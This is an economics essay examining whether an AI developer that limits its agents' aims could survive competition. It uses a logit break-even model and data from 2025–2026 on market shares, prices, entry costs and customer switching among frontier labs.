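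Productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth in the median industry, depending on the country. Almost all of that came from changes in a firm's relative productivity rather than its level. By the paper's typical estimates, a firm that falls 10% behind its industry and stays there loses about 2% of its sales in the first year and nothing further after that.

An earlier study by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), *Corporate performances and market selection*, found an even weaker link in Italy and France, where productivity typically explained less than 5% of the variation in growth and most often less than 3%. Productivity strongly affected profit margins, but efficient firms didn't turn their higher profits into faster growth. If AI developers resembled these manufacturers, a developer with a bounded product would see its margins shrink long before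 it lost much market share.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The four-country data don't distinguish firms that closed from firms that stopped appearing in the database, so the estimates cover growth among the remaining firms but not exit. Productivity is also only loosely related to the quality customers notice. And Dosi and his co-authors suspect that selection looks weak partly because the comparison includes firms that don't really compete. A Fiat 500, an Audi A4 and a Ferrari are all cars, but hardly anyone chooses between them. Selection could be strong within each segment and still look weak across the industry. Two general-purpose AI agents at the same price are more like two cars in the same segment.

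Some firms may satisfice, as in Cyert and March's account, and not try to grow, but it would be odd to count on that among frontier developers.

The finding about levels and changes seems more useful. Under the replicator equation, a product with a constant disadvantage loses share every year. The manufacturing data look more like a one-time loss, after which the firm continues at a slightly smaller size. The standard model of customer choice also predicts a one-time loss, and it can be used to calculate the performance gap at which a developer would break even.

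### A worked example

The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any actual developer. It uses the logit model, which economists often use to analyze mergers. Caradonna, Miller and Sheu (2021), in *Mergers, Entry, and Consumer Welfare*, set it out as follows. Each buyer gets a utility of v − ap plus a random personal taste from a product, where v is the product's quality, p its price and a the buyers' sensitivity to price. Each buyer picks the product with the highest utility, or none. A product's share of all potential buyers is then

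s = exp(v − ap) / (1 + Σ exp(v_k − ap_k)),

where the sum runs over all the products on offer and the 1 stands for buying none.

Let M be the number of potential buyers, c the cost of serving one of them, and F the fixed cost. A developer with one product earns Ms(p − c) − F. If it raises its price a little, it earns more from the customers who stay and loses the margin on those who leave. The two effects balance when the markup p − c equals 1/(a(1 − s)). It helps to write this with the odds o = s/(1 − s), which are 3 to 7, or 0.43, for a share of 30%. The best markup is then

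p − c = (1 + o)/a,

and profit before fixed cost comes to Mo/a. To cover F, the developer needs odds of at least

m = aF/M.

Now let the developer's quality fall while its rivals keep their prices. It loses customers, and it also lowers its price, because a smaller share makes a smaller markup optimal. Substituting the best price into the share formula shows that ln(o) + o falls by exactly as much as quality does. Quality can therefore fall until the odds have gone from o to m, which gives

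break-even gap = ln(o/m) + (o − m).

The term o − m is the part of the gap that the developer offsets with a lower price, and the logarithm is the part that drives customers away. Dividing the result by the parameter a converts it from units of utility into money.

The example starts with three identical developers, each with 30% of potential buyers, while the remaining 10% buy nothing. One developer then switches to bounded systems. The table compares high and low fixed costs, and also includes a market with ten developers.

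| Market before the switch | Fixed costs as a share of profit | Break-even gap | Gap as a share of the markup | Developer's share of buyers at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers with 30% each | 80% | 0.31 | 22% | 25.5% |
| Three developers with 30% each | 30% | 1.50 | 105% | 11.4% |
| Ten developers with 9% each | 80% | 0.24 | 22% | 7.3% |

Suppose each of the three developers sells a €20 monthly subscription that costs €6 to serve, a markup of €14. The bounded-aim developer survives if the bound makes its product worth up to about €3 a month less to customers under the heavy burden, or almost €15 less under the light one.

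Going from three developers to ten cuts the Herfindahl index from 0.33 to 0.10, but the break-even gap stays at 22% of the markup. The formula explains why. If fixed costs take a fraction φ of profit, the gap as a share of the markup is

(1 − s) ln(1/φ) + s(1 − φ).

With φ at 80%, this lies between 20% and 22% whatever the developer's share. With φ at 30%, it lies between 70% and 120%. The performance gap a developer can survive depends far more on its profit relative to its fixed costs than on how many competitors it has.

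The number of developers matters indirectly, because it affects each one's profit. The ten developers in the table carry the same 80% burden as the three only because the example gives each of them a fixed cost less than a quarter as large. If each had to pay as much as the three do, all ten would lose money, even in the light-burden case. High fixed costs thus limit the number of developers without necessarily leaving the survivors anything to spare. Spare profit also attracts newcomers. In the model of Caradonna and her co-authors, an outsider enters whenever its profit would exceed the cost of entry. By the same equations, eight identical developers could cover the fixed cost in the light-burden case, so the three keep their room only if something other than the fixed cost keeps the other five out.

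### What widens the gap

Product differentiation widens the break-even gap by making buyers less sensitive to price. In the heavy-burden case, if price sensitivity (a) halves and market shares stay the same, the markup doubles to €28 and fixed costs take 40% of profit instead of 80%. The break-even gap then rises from 0.31 to 1.17, or from €3 to about €23 a month. Measurements are needed to show how attached buyers of AI systems are to one product.

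Investors can widen the gap a developer could survive by paying part of its fixed cost. If they cover a quarter of it and ask for nothing back for now, the fixed cost left to the developer falls from 80% to 60% of its profit, and the break-even gap more than doubles, to 0.68 or about €7. A developer whose fixed costs exceed its profit has a negative break-even gap, so without outside money it would need a better product than its rivals to survive.

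A bounded agent that is cheaper to run also gains some room, since a saving of €1 per customer offsets €1 of the gap.

In this model, rivals' reactions slightly widen the gap the bounded developer can survive, because rivals' profit-maximizing markups rise as they gain its customers. With the equations that Caradonna and colleagues derive for this adjustment, the gap rises from 0.31 to 0.34 in the heavy-burden case and from 1.50 to about 1.64 in the light-burden case.

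It would help much more if the rivals adopted the same bound, because customers could then avoid it only by buying nothing. This resembles Alchian's example of a race in which all the competitors loaf. Each of the three developers with heavy fixed costs could survive a fall in quality of about 1.10, or €11 a month, which is more than three times what one developer could survive alone. At that point, 23% of potential buyers would buy nothing.

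### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that tastes vary without limit. With a light burden, the developer survives a gap larger than its markup. The average buyer would then prefer a rival at full price even if the developer sold at cost, so its sales come from the minority who happen to like its product anyway. Morrow and Skerlos (2010), in *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand*, point out that every product in the standard model has some chance of finding a buyer, however bad it is. When they limit how much buyers can spend, some products can drop out of the market.

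The outcome can be much harsher if buyers agree on which product is better and differ only in how much they will pay for quality. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, showed that the number of firms that can coexist may then have an upper limit. Competition among the best products can push their prices so low that nobody wants a worse one, even if it is sold at cost. If customers see a bound purely as a defect, this is probably the better model, and the break-even gap could be close to zero. The logit model suits a market where some customers like the bound or stay for other reasons.

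The logit model also assumes that departing customers spread over the alternatives in proportion to their shares, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Of those who leave one of the three developers, 43% go to each rival and 14% stop buying. In reality, most might go to whichever rival sells the most similar agent. *Logit or Leave It?* (Zetenyi and Beckford, 2024) recounts how this property caused trouble in an antitrust case over Google's app store, where the judge excluded an expert's analysis because it relied on a formula derived from the logit model.

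Morrow and Skerlos note another assumption, that no product ever sells out. AI developers need computing power to serve each customer, and a rival that runs short can't take on everyone who wants to switch. A rival's shortage would protect a bounded product until the shortage ended.

The model covers a single period, but developers have to pay for a new AI model every generation. A developer that earns less from this generation may have less to spend on the next, so the gap can grow even if the bound itself lowers performance no more than before. If the gap widens by 0.3 with each generation, the developer with heavy fixed costs barely breaks even in the first generation and loses money in the second, while the one with light fixed costs can keep going for five generations.

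## How concentrated the frontier is and what entry costs

Dozens of companies develop language models, but a few of them collect most of the money. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period.

Few of these developers are near the top. For each level of quality, measured by an index of common benchmarks, the OECD identifies the cheapest model. The developers of these models make up what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, and their number rose from two to eight in three years. A place there typically lasts only a few months. The eight are not quite the same as frontier developers, because a company can qualify with a mediocre model if it is the cheapest at that quality, and a company with an excellent model misses out if a rival sells the same quality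 for less.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, so prices halved about once a year. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought*, which covers five benchmarks, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen much faster, by about 13-fold a year since 2023. The methods differ, but on either estimate a developer can't charge the same price for the same model for long. At Roodman's rate, a system that costs twice as much for the same result is about three months behind.

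A lower price per token (the unit of text by which developers bill) does not always mean a lower bill. The OECD notes that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. A bounded agent that stops early would save money for a customer who pays by the token, which would partly offset the performance gap, but its developer would sell fewer tokens. Under a flat subscription, the developer would keep the saving.

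The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because entry costs are high, yet it also describes technological leadership as highly contested. A market can have only a few leading firms without any of them being secure in its position. For a developer considering a bounded-aim system, the security of its position probably matters more than the number of its rivals.

### Who gets paid

Market shares are hard to find, as the OECD notes, and the available figures measure different things. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, estimates what companies pay to access models directly through an API, the interface that lets software call a model. Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in figures that make the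 company look strong.

Revenue figures point the same way, though. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) compares run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August, triple the figure a year earlier. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*) and OpenAI took in $10 billion (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*).

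The lead looks much smaller when every customer counts equally. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, tracks how many of its US customers pay each AI developer each month. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least half of the paying businesses must have paid both companies.

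Ramp's data cover more than 85,000 businesses, and a business counts if it made at least one payment in the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Many of Ramp's customers are technology companies, and the data miss large corporations that use other expense systems (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
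| Combined revenue run rate of the two largest labs (You and Bye) | End of 2025: OpenAI 70%, Anthropic 30% | Summer 2026: Anthropic 62%, OpenAI 38% |
| Business spending on API access (Menlo Ventures) | 2025: Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2026: Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Businesses on Ramp that pay the developer (Kitson; Kharazian) | May 2026: Anthropic 41%, OpenAI 39% | October 2026: Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |

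The consumer market may also look different. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) cites 2025 web-traffic data in which Google's Gemini was more popular than ChatGPT for chatting.

According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses. They are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The biggest spenders pay a median of $10,200 per employee per month, while the median business pays about $16. A typical business might never notice that its agent stops early, but a software company that spends thousands of dollars per engineer would be much more likely to. If only such customers left, a developer could lose most of its revenue.

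### What the swings say about selection

OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places in revenue within eight months, much faster than any change in rank Dosi and colleagues found among manufacturers. Google's loss of share is even more informative, because Google had money, chips, researchers and a huge existing customer base.

The market also became more concentrated over the same period. The three shares in Menlo's estimate give a Herfindahl index of at least 0.28 in 2025 and 0.41 in 2026. The index rose because buyers were moving quickly toward the models they preferred, much as it rose in Boone and colleagues' simulation when competition got tougher. The increase therefore does not show that pressure on the leaders eased, which is how a rising index is usually read.

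Menlo estimates that business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API revenue more than doubled even though its share fell by more than half. A developer with a bounded-aim design could likewise lose share for some time without losing revenue, as long as the market keeps growing fast enough. There are signs that growth has slowed. In October 2026, Ramp customers' spending on tokens grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic.

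These swings show that a large share of spending can move within a year, but they don't measure the effect of bounding a model's aims. Kitson reports that companies regularly switch suppliers when new models come out. Price, data policies and supply shortages can also move customers. Kharazian, for example, thought Anthropic's expensive Fable model had struggled partly because of its rules on storing customers' data.

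### What a newcomer has to pay for

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training, which creates a general model from vast amounts of data, is a large fixed cost. Adapting the model to each use adds a smaller fixed cost. Serving customers costs comparatively little per request. A developer can therefore lower its average cost by serving more customers, and it can reuse one model for copyediting, programming and health advice.

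The computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. By another estimate, spending on frontier systems had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. If that pace has continued, a comparable training run in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion. That figure is an extrapolation, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs that come before the final one.

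Matching an existing model can cost far less than beating the best one. Küsters and Kullas put the cost of training V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at $5.6 million. DeepSeek used V3 as the basis for R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's much older GPT-4.

Company-wide spending is a better guide to what staying at the frontier costs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. A newcomer without customers would not need to spend as much, because part of the money presumably goes to serving users.

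Chips and data centers are expensive, but a newcomer can rent them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63% of the world's cloud market in mid-2025, and Küsters and Kullas credit them with giving smaller firms access to chips they could not buy themselves. Renting carries risks, though, because all three also develop or fund AI models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft had considerable leverage over OpenAI as its exclusive cloud provider at the time. Nearly everyone also depends on Nvidia, which sells 80% to 92% of AI chips, depending on the segment. Developers have built much of their software around Nvidia's programming tools and would have to rewrite a lot of it to switch to other chips.

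A newcomer also competes with the incumbents for new capacity. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months and that 72% of the world's total since 2022 has gone to the United States. Electricity and grid connections have also become bottlenecks, and Küsters and Kullas expect that only the largest companies can reliably secure them. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier computing, though lenders may view a company with no revenue differently.

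Data costs less than computing power. OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each copyrighted work. Küsters and Kullas consider licensing costs manageable for frontier labs but a barrier for smaller developers. Newer training methods rely more on carefully built practice tasks and AI-generated data, which reduces the advantage of owning a large archive of text.

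Money alone may not get a newcomer the staff it needs. It takes years to become an expert in frontier models, so the supply of experts can't grow quickly when salaries rise. Korinek and Vipra add that researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so newcomers must pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. But some researchers leave to start their own companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in France.

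Finally, a newcomer has to reach customers. Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office software, and the OECD warns that bundling and default settings can shut out rivals. Distribution didn't protect Google's share of API spending, but that figure excludes customers who use the AI in Gmail. Bundling could help a bounded agent, since people who get an agent with their office software may not compare it with others.

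The US government may be adding another hurdle. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the resulting system works like licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A month's delay would take up much of a lead that lasts only a few months, and established labs can probably handle the process more easily. The system would be an entry barrier only if it burdened newcomers more than incumbents, which isn't clear yet.

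### Costs paid once and costs paid every generation

Developers must pay a recurring fixed cost for every model generation, regardless of sales. Such a cost can keep newcomers out as effectively as a one-time cost, but it leaves incumbents with much less slack.

If entering a market costs €10 billion once and investors want a return of 10% a year, a newcomer will stay away unless it expects to earn at least €1 billion a year above its running costs. Each incumbent has already paid the entry cost, so it can earn almost €1 billion a year above its running costs without attracting new competitors, and it could spend that money on a bounded-aim design.

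Now suppose that entry itself is free, but every developer has to spend €1 billion a year on a new model. A newcomer still needs to earn €1 billion a year above its other costs. The incumbent now has the same expense, so if its earnings are just too low to attract newcomers, it makes no profit. This is close to what economists call a contestable market, where the threat of entry holds down profits even when there are only a few incumbents.

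AI development seems closer to the second case. A developer builds its reputation and its first research team once, and pays once to settle a lawsuit over old training data. But it needs a new training run for every generation and must keep paying for research, salaries, data licenses and newer chips. Data centers fall in between, because the buildings and power lines outlast the chips.

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model had reached third place among developers on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete at the frontier. The business, now called SpaceXAI, was still small in October 2026, but the share of Ramp's customers that paid it had risen from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month.

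A developer also has little time to earn back what a model cost. Suppose a model's price falls 47% every quarter, in line with Roodman's estimate, while token sales stay constant. Even if the developer sold the model forever, total revenue from it would be only about 2.1 times the first quarter's. Growing demand can raise that total considerably, but the developer will soon need a new model anyway.

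Menlo estimates that AI deployment brings in $1.70 for every dollar spent on training models, which gives a rough idea of the burden across the industry. Frontier labs collect 69% of business spending on deployment, or about $1.17 of that $1.70. If they did all the training and spent 30% of their revenue on serving customers, they would have about 82 cents left to cover each dollar of training, so their break-even gap would be negative. The true burden is probably lighter, because other companies train models too and the figure seems to leave out consumer subscriptions. It still looks much closer to the heavy burden in the logit example, where fixed costs take 80% of profit, than to the light one.

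A light fixed-cost burden can also become heavy as a developer grows. Suppose fixed costs start at 30% of a developer's profit before those costs. If that profit triples every year while fixed costs quadruple, the share rises to 40% after one year and 95% after four, leaving the developer little slack despite its rapid growth.

Long-term contracts make this harder to reverse. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic has about $448 billion of spending commitments due before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, while its customers mostly pay by use, often without long contracts. If a bound drove some customers away, revenue would drop at once but the spending commitments would stay the same. A developer could save money by skipping a generation of models, but it would then have to sell a model that was older as well as bounded.

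### How developers have left the frontier

Several young AI companies stopped competing at the frontier in 2024 without going bankrupt. In March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup it had already invested in, and agreed to pay $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy". They think rising costs played an important part, because a market of a given size can support fewer developers as each new model needs a larger investment.

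None of the three companies failed because it had limited its systems, but a developer of bounded-aim systems could lose control of its design in the same way. After such a deal, a startup's researchers can continue working at the larger company, but that company decides what they build. This could happen to a developer that fell behind on funding rather than on quality.

Meta's first Llama model was clearly below the frontier when it came out in February 2023. Korinek and Vipra argue that Meta could be a relevant player only by giving the model away, so that competition had in effect pushed its price to zero. This resembles the case Shaked and Sutton described in which nobody will pay for the lower-quality product. Meta could afford to give the model away because it earns its money from advertising, and free models also helped people who make content for its platforms. A company that depends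 on selling access to its models could not have done the same.

However, Llama was less capable in general, whereas a bounded agent might be just as capable within its limits. Buyers might therefore pay for a bounded agent even if they would pay nothing for a weak model.

### Could one developer take the whole market?

Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that one developer pulls so far ahead that the others can no longer compete. Digital platforms went through something similar. Many companies entered in the hope of monopoly profits, competed fiercely and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn those profits.

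Some of the forces behind that history are weaker in AI. A ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, whereas a social network is useless without them. Data from users improves models, but it isn't the main source of progress. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that lagging firms can even benefit if extra data soon stops helping much. But economies of scale are at least as strong as they were for platforms, and habit also keeps users from switching. Rising investment costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support. The market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether costs or the market will grow faster.

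Their most distinctive argument is that the leading lab could keep extending its lead by using AI to build better AI, as long as progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly. A lab with better internal models can develop its next model sooner, and that model is an even better tool for building the one after it.

Whether the lead grows depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. Suppose two labs follow the same path six months apart, and each speeds up as its own models improve. The second lab then reaches every level exactly six months after the first, however strong the feedback is. But if capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable at any moment, and if it doubles every two months, the leader is eight times as capable. The lead in time grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more revenue to spend on chips.

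The leading developer has changed often so far. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a large lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, OpenAI's best model then had only a 55% chance of beating Google's and a 58% chance of beating the fourth-place model. In 2024, Küsters and Kullas expected a "winner-takes-most" market, but they had changed their minds by January 2026. OpenAI later lost its lead in revenue. A market study by Demirer and co-authors supports the OECD's finding that positions at the frontier change often.

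This is good evidence that the feedback had not been strong enough to decide the race. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because labs have only recently begun to hand over much of their research to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help build their successors, and proposes tracking how much of the research they do. Leaderboards also rank only publicly available models, so a lab whose unreleased models were far ahead could look like one competitor among several.

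The leaders have also been changing places within a smaller group. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of business spending on API access rose from 67% to 86% in a single year, and Küsters and Kullas warn that the cost of the next generation of models could concentrate the market again. If one lab pulled far ahead, it could probably accept a large loss of performance from bounding its systems, because they might still be better than anything its rivals sold. Until then, each lab has a reason to use any slack it has to try to become that leader.

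## Product differentiation and switching costs

A developer that has fallen behind can keep its customers if its product differs from its rivals' in ways those customers value. Suppose two companies sell bookkeeping agents for €20 a month, and each agent works inside a different accounting program. A customer who switched to the agent that doesn't fit their program would lose convenience worth €6 a month. If the first company bounds its agent's aims and this makes the agent worth €4 a month less to each customer, its customers still prefer it by €2. They leave if the rival's agent then becomes worth €3 a month more to them.

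Products are horizontally differentiated when customers disagree about which is better at the same price, and vertically differentiated when they all agree on the ranking. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, argues that horizontal differentiation is particularly important in AI. Companies release better models many times a year, so none can expect always to have the best one. A company without the best model can still charge a markup if some customers prefer its model for other reasons. A bound on an agent's aims could be either kind of difference. It is vertical if every buyer sees it as a defect, but some buyers may prefer an agent that stops, which would make it horizontal.

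Fradkin describes a model that kept its customers after a cheaper, higher-scoring rival appeared. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. In the first weeks after Gemini's release, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, still used Claude more than Gemini. Fradkin suggests that they may have trusted the brand, that Claude may have worked better with their coding tools, or that it may have had qualities the benchmark missed. The first two explanations would mean that customers tolerated a weaker model. If the third is right, Claude wasn't weaker for them, and the example doesn't show that buyers accept a performance gap.

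### Signs that customers stay

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this market. It combines prices and usage from OpenRouter with records of what firms bought through Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter offers nearly every model that businesses can access through an API, but its customers are mostly young software companies, and programming made up almost half of recent use. The Azure records, from July 2023 to June 2025, probably include more established firms, but those firms could choose from only a few models, mostly OpenAI's. Two of the study's four authors work at Microsoft and a third also works at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis uses only the OpenRouter data.

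The developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them. Demirer and colleagues find that these models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on an index of eight benchmarks. They nevertheless put the open-weight share of tokens at consistently under 30%. Their own chart shows that share rising to 45% in August 2025 before falling back to 25% in December, but closed models led all year. Either the index leaves out something customers value, or customers value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, less support or worries about privacy.

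People who pay ten times as much for the same score are not choosing on score and price alone, which suggests that closed developers have some leeway on both. But all closed developers share this advantage over open-weight models, so it doesn't protect them from each other. The advantage has also weakened. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 78% of its tokens in late November 2026, although closed models still received almost three-quarters of the spending.

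New Claude models mainly replaced older ones. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet had a similar effect on its predecessor. Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after each launch, so another event in the same weeks could have distorted the result. Still, many customers seem to have chosen among Claude models and paid little attention to other developers' models.

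A bounded model might compete first with the same developer's older, unbounded one. Use of Claude 3.7 remained substantial after Claude 4 appeared, so some customers do stay with an old model. A developer could prevent this by withdrawing the old model, but its customers would then have to choose a new one and might look at rivals. The launches in the study were all improvements, so we can't infer from them how customers would react to a new version that did less.

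Azure's customers also concentrated their spending. A little over half used only one model in a given month. Of those that used at least two in June 2025, most relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, and Demirer and colleagues think the remaining use was mainly experimentation. However, the records probably overstate loyalty, because a firm that used an OpenAI model on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere would count as using one model.

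Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly use responds to price. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so comparing these hosts on the same day holds model quality constant. They found a price elasticity of 1.11, meaning a host that raised its price by 10% would lose about 10% of its tokens. Some of that response comes from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when customers let it choose the host.

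The elasticity of 1.11 is a poor guide to how many customers a performance gap would drive away. The estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, while a performance gap would last for months, and Demirer and colleagues expect larger responses over longer periods. Taken at face value, it suggests a lot of slack, since one would expect customers to switch even less readily between different models than between copies of the same one. But a developer facing that elasticity would maximize profit with a markup of about 90% of its price, compared with 70% in the earlier example of a €20 subscription, and competing hosts of identical models surely can't sustain margins that high.

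### Signs that customers leave quickly

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage. They had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. In much of this turnover, customers stayed with the same developer, moving from one Claude model to the next. But the leading developer also changed. Anthropic reached 50% of OpenRouter's tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took the lead at one point.

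Rivals can also gain share without taking anyone's customers. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that was free in one popular app, and it won a large share of the market within a week. Use of the other leading models continued on the same trend, so xAI seems to have attracted new demand.

Customer loyalty does little to protect a developer's market share when the market is growing quickly. Spending on OpenRouter in the year to November 2026 was nine times the previous year's, so a developer that began with a 30% share, kept all its customers at the same level of spending and won no new business would have ended with about 3%. A bounded product has to attract new customers, and neither habit nor switching costs help with that.

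Customers also shift their spending more often than the Azure records suggest. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway through which applications send requests to many developers' models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), three in five of its larger customers moved at least a quarter of their use to different models between June and July 2026. These companies had chosen a service built for switching, so they are probably less loyal than most customers.

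In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for three weeks. When the model came back, daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. This suggests that many earlier users had found a replacement they were happy with, though it isn't proof, since the number of teams may have grown a lot.

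### High prices and what they pay for

In the same month, Anthropic received most of the money spent on the gateway while charging the highest prices. The table uses Vercel's figures, which leave out discounts because Vercel values every request at the developer's list price.

| Developers, July 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price per token relative to the gateway average |
|---|---|---|---|
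| Anthropic | 30% | 65% | 2.2 |
| Four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai) | 36% | 9% | 0.24 |
| All others, including OpenAI and Google | 34% | 26% | 0.8 |

Anthropic's average price was 4.4 times the other developers' combined average. Customers could have switched by changing one line of code, so lock-in probably doesn't explain the gap. Vercel thinks customers first decide how good a model a task needs, then compare prices among the models that are good enough. Coding fits that description, since DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens but Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

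If Vercel is right, customers pay the premium for a vertical difference, and a developer loses it when its model is no longer good enough for the demanding work. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but show no clear decline for flagship models. A bounded system that fell out of the top class would therefore face much harsher price competition. The loss would be more sudden than in the logit model, where a slightly larger gap always means slightly fewer customers. But a bounded system that was still good enough for the demanding work could keep the premium even if it wasn't the best.

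Token prices can also mislead, because a better model may finish a job with fewer tokens or fewer attempts. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that the models with the most expensive tokens complete work at the lowest cost. If so, customers who look indifferent to price may be tracking their costs carefully, and they would notice an agent that finished fewer jobs.

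Most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale, and their successors often launch at a similar price, so customers get better models rather than cheaper ones. The token-weighted median score of the models in use on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A developer that stopped improving its models would disappoint customers who are used to getting more each year for the same money.

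Anthropic did not keep its position on every platform. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that OpenAI passed Anthropic in weekly spending on OpenRouter in September 2026, for the first time since February 2024. According to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026), Google's share of the platform's combined spending on Google and Anthropic rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%, after Google launched a new Gemini 4 model. Some of the highest-paying customers seem to switch within days when a rival releases a better model.

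### What it costs to switch

Customers who use an AI system directly may find it harder to switch providers than software companies do. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that people can't easily take their chat history, or the personalization built on it, to another provider. Businesses store documents and agents' memories with a provider, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this lock-in can increase even while prices fall.

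Some costs of switching are small. Developers charge much less for text they have already processed and kept in a cache, so a customer whose agent moves to another provider pays the full rate for that text once. According to OpenRouter, the full rate is nearly eight times the cached rate. But an agent's conversation with a model averages 112 turns, so paying the full rate once adds only modestly to the bill. This may discourage a customer from switching in the middle of a job, but it hardly matters between jobs.

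*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would choose a cheaper one, and 35% would move to a competitor or stop using AI tools. In the invented example of three developers selling a €20 subscription, the same increase would drive away 32%, so the example's assumptions look reasonable for consumers. But the sample is tiny, and people often don't do what they say they would. A price rise is also easier to notice than a bound that makes the product worth €5 less, so a bound might drive away fewer people at first.

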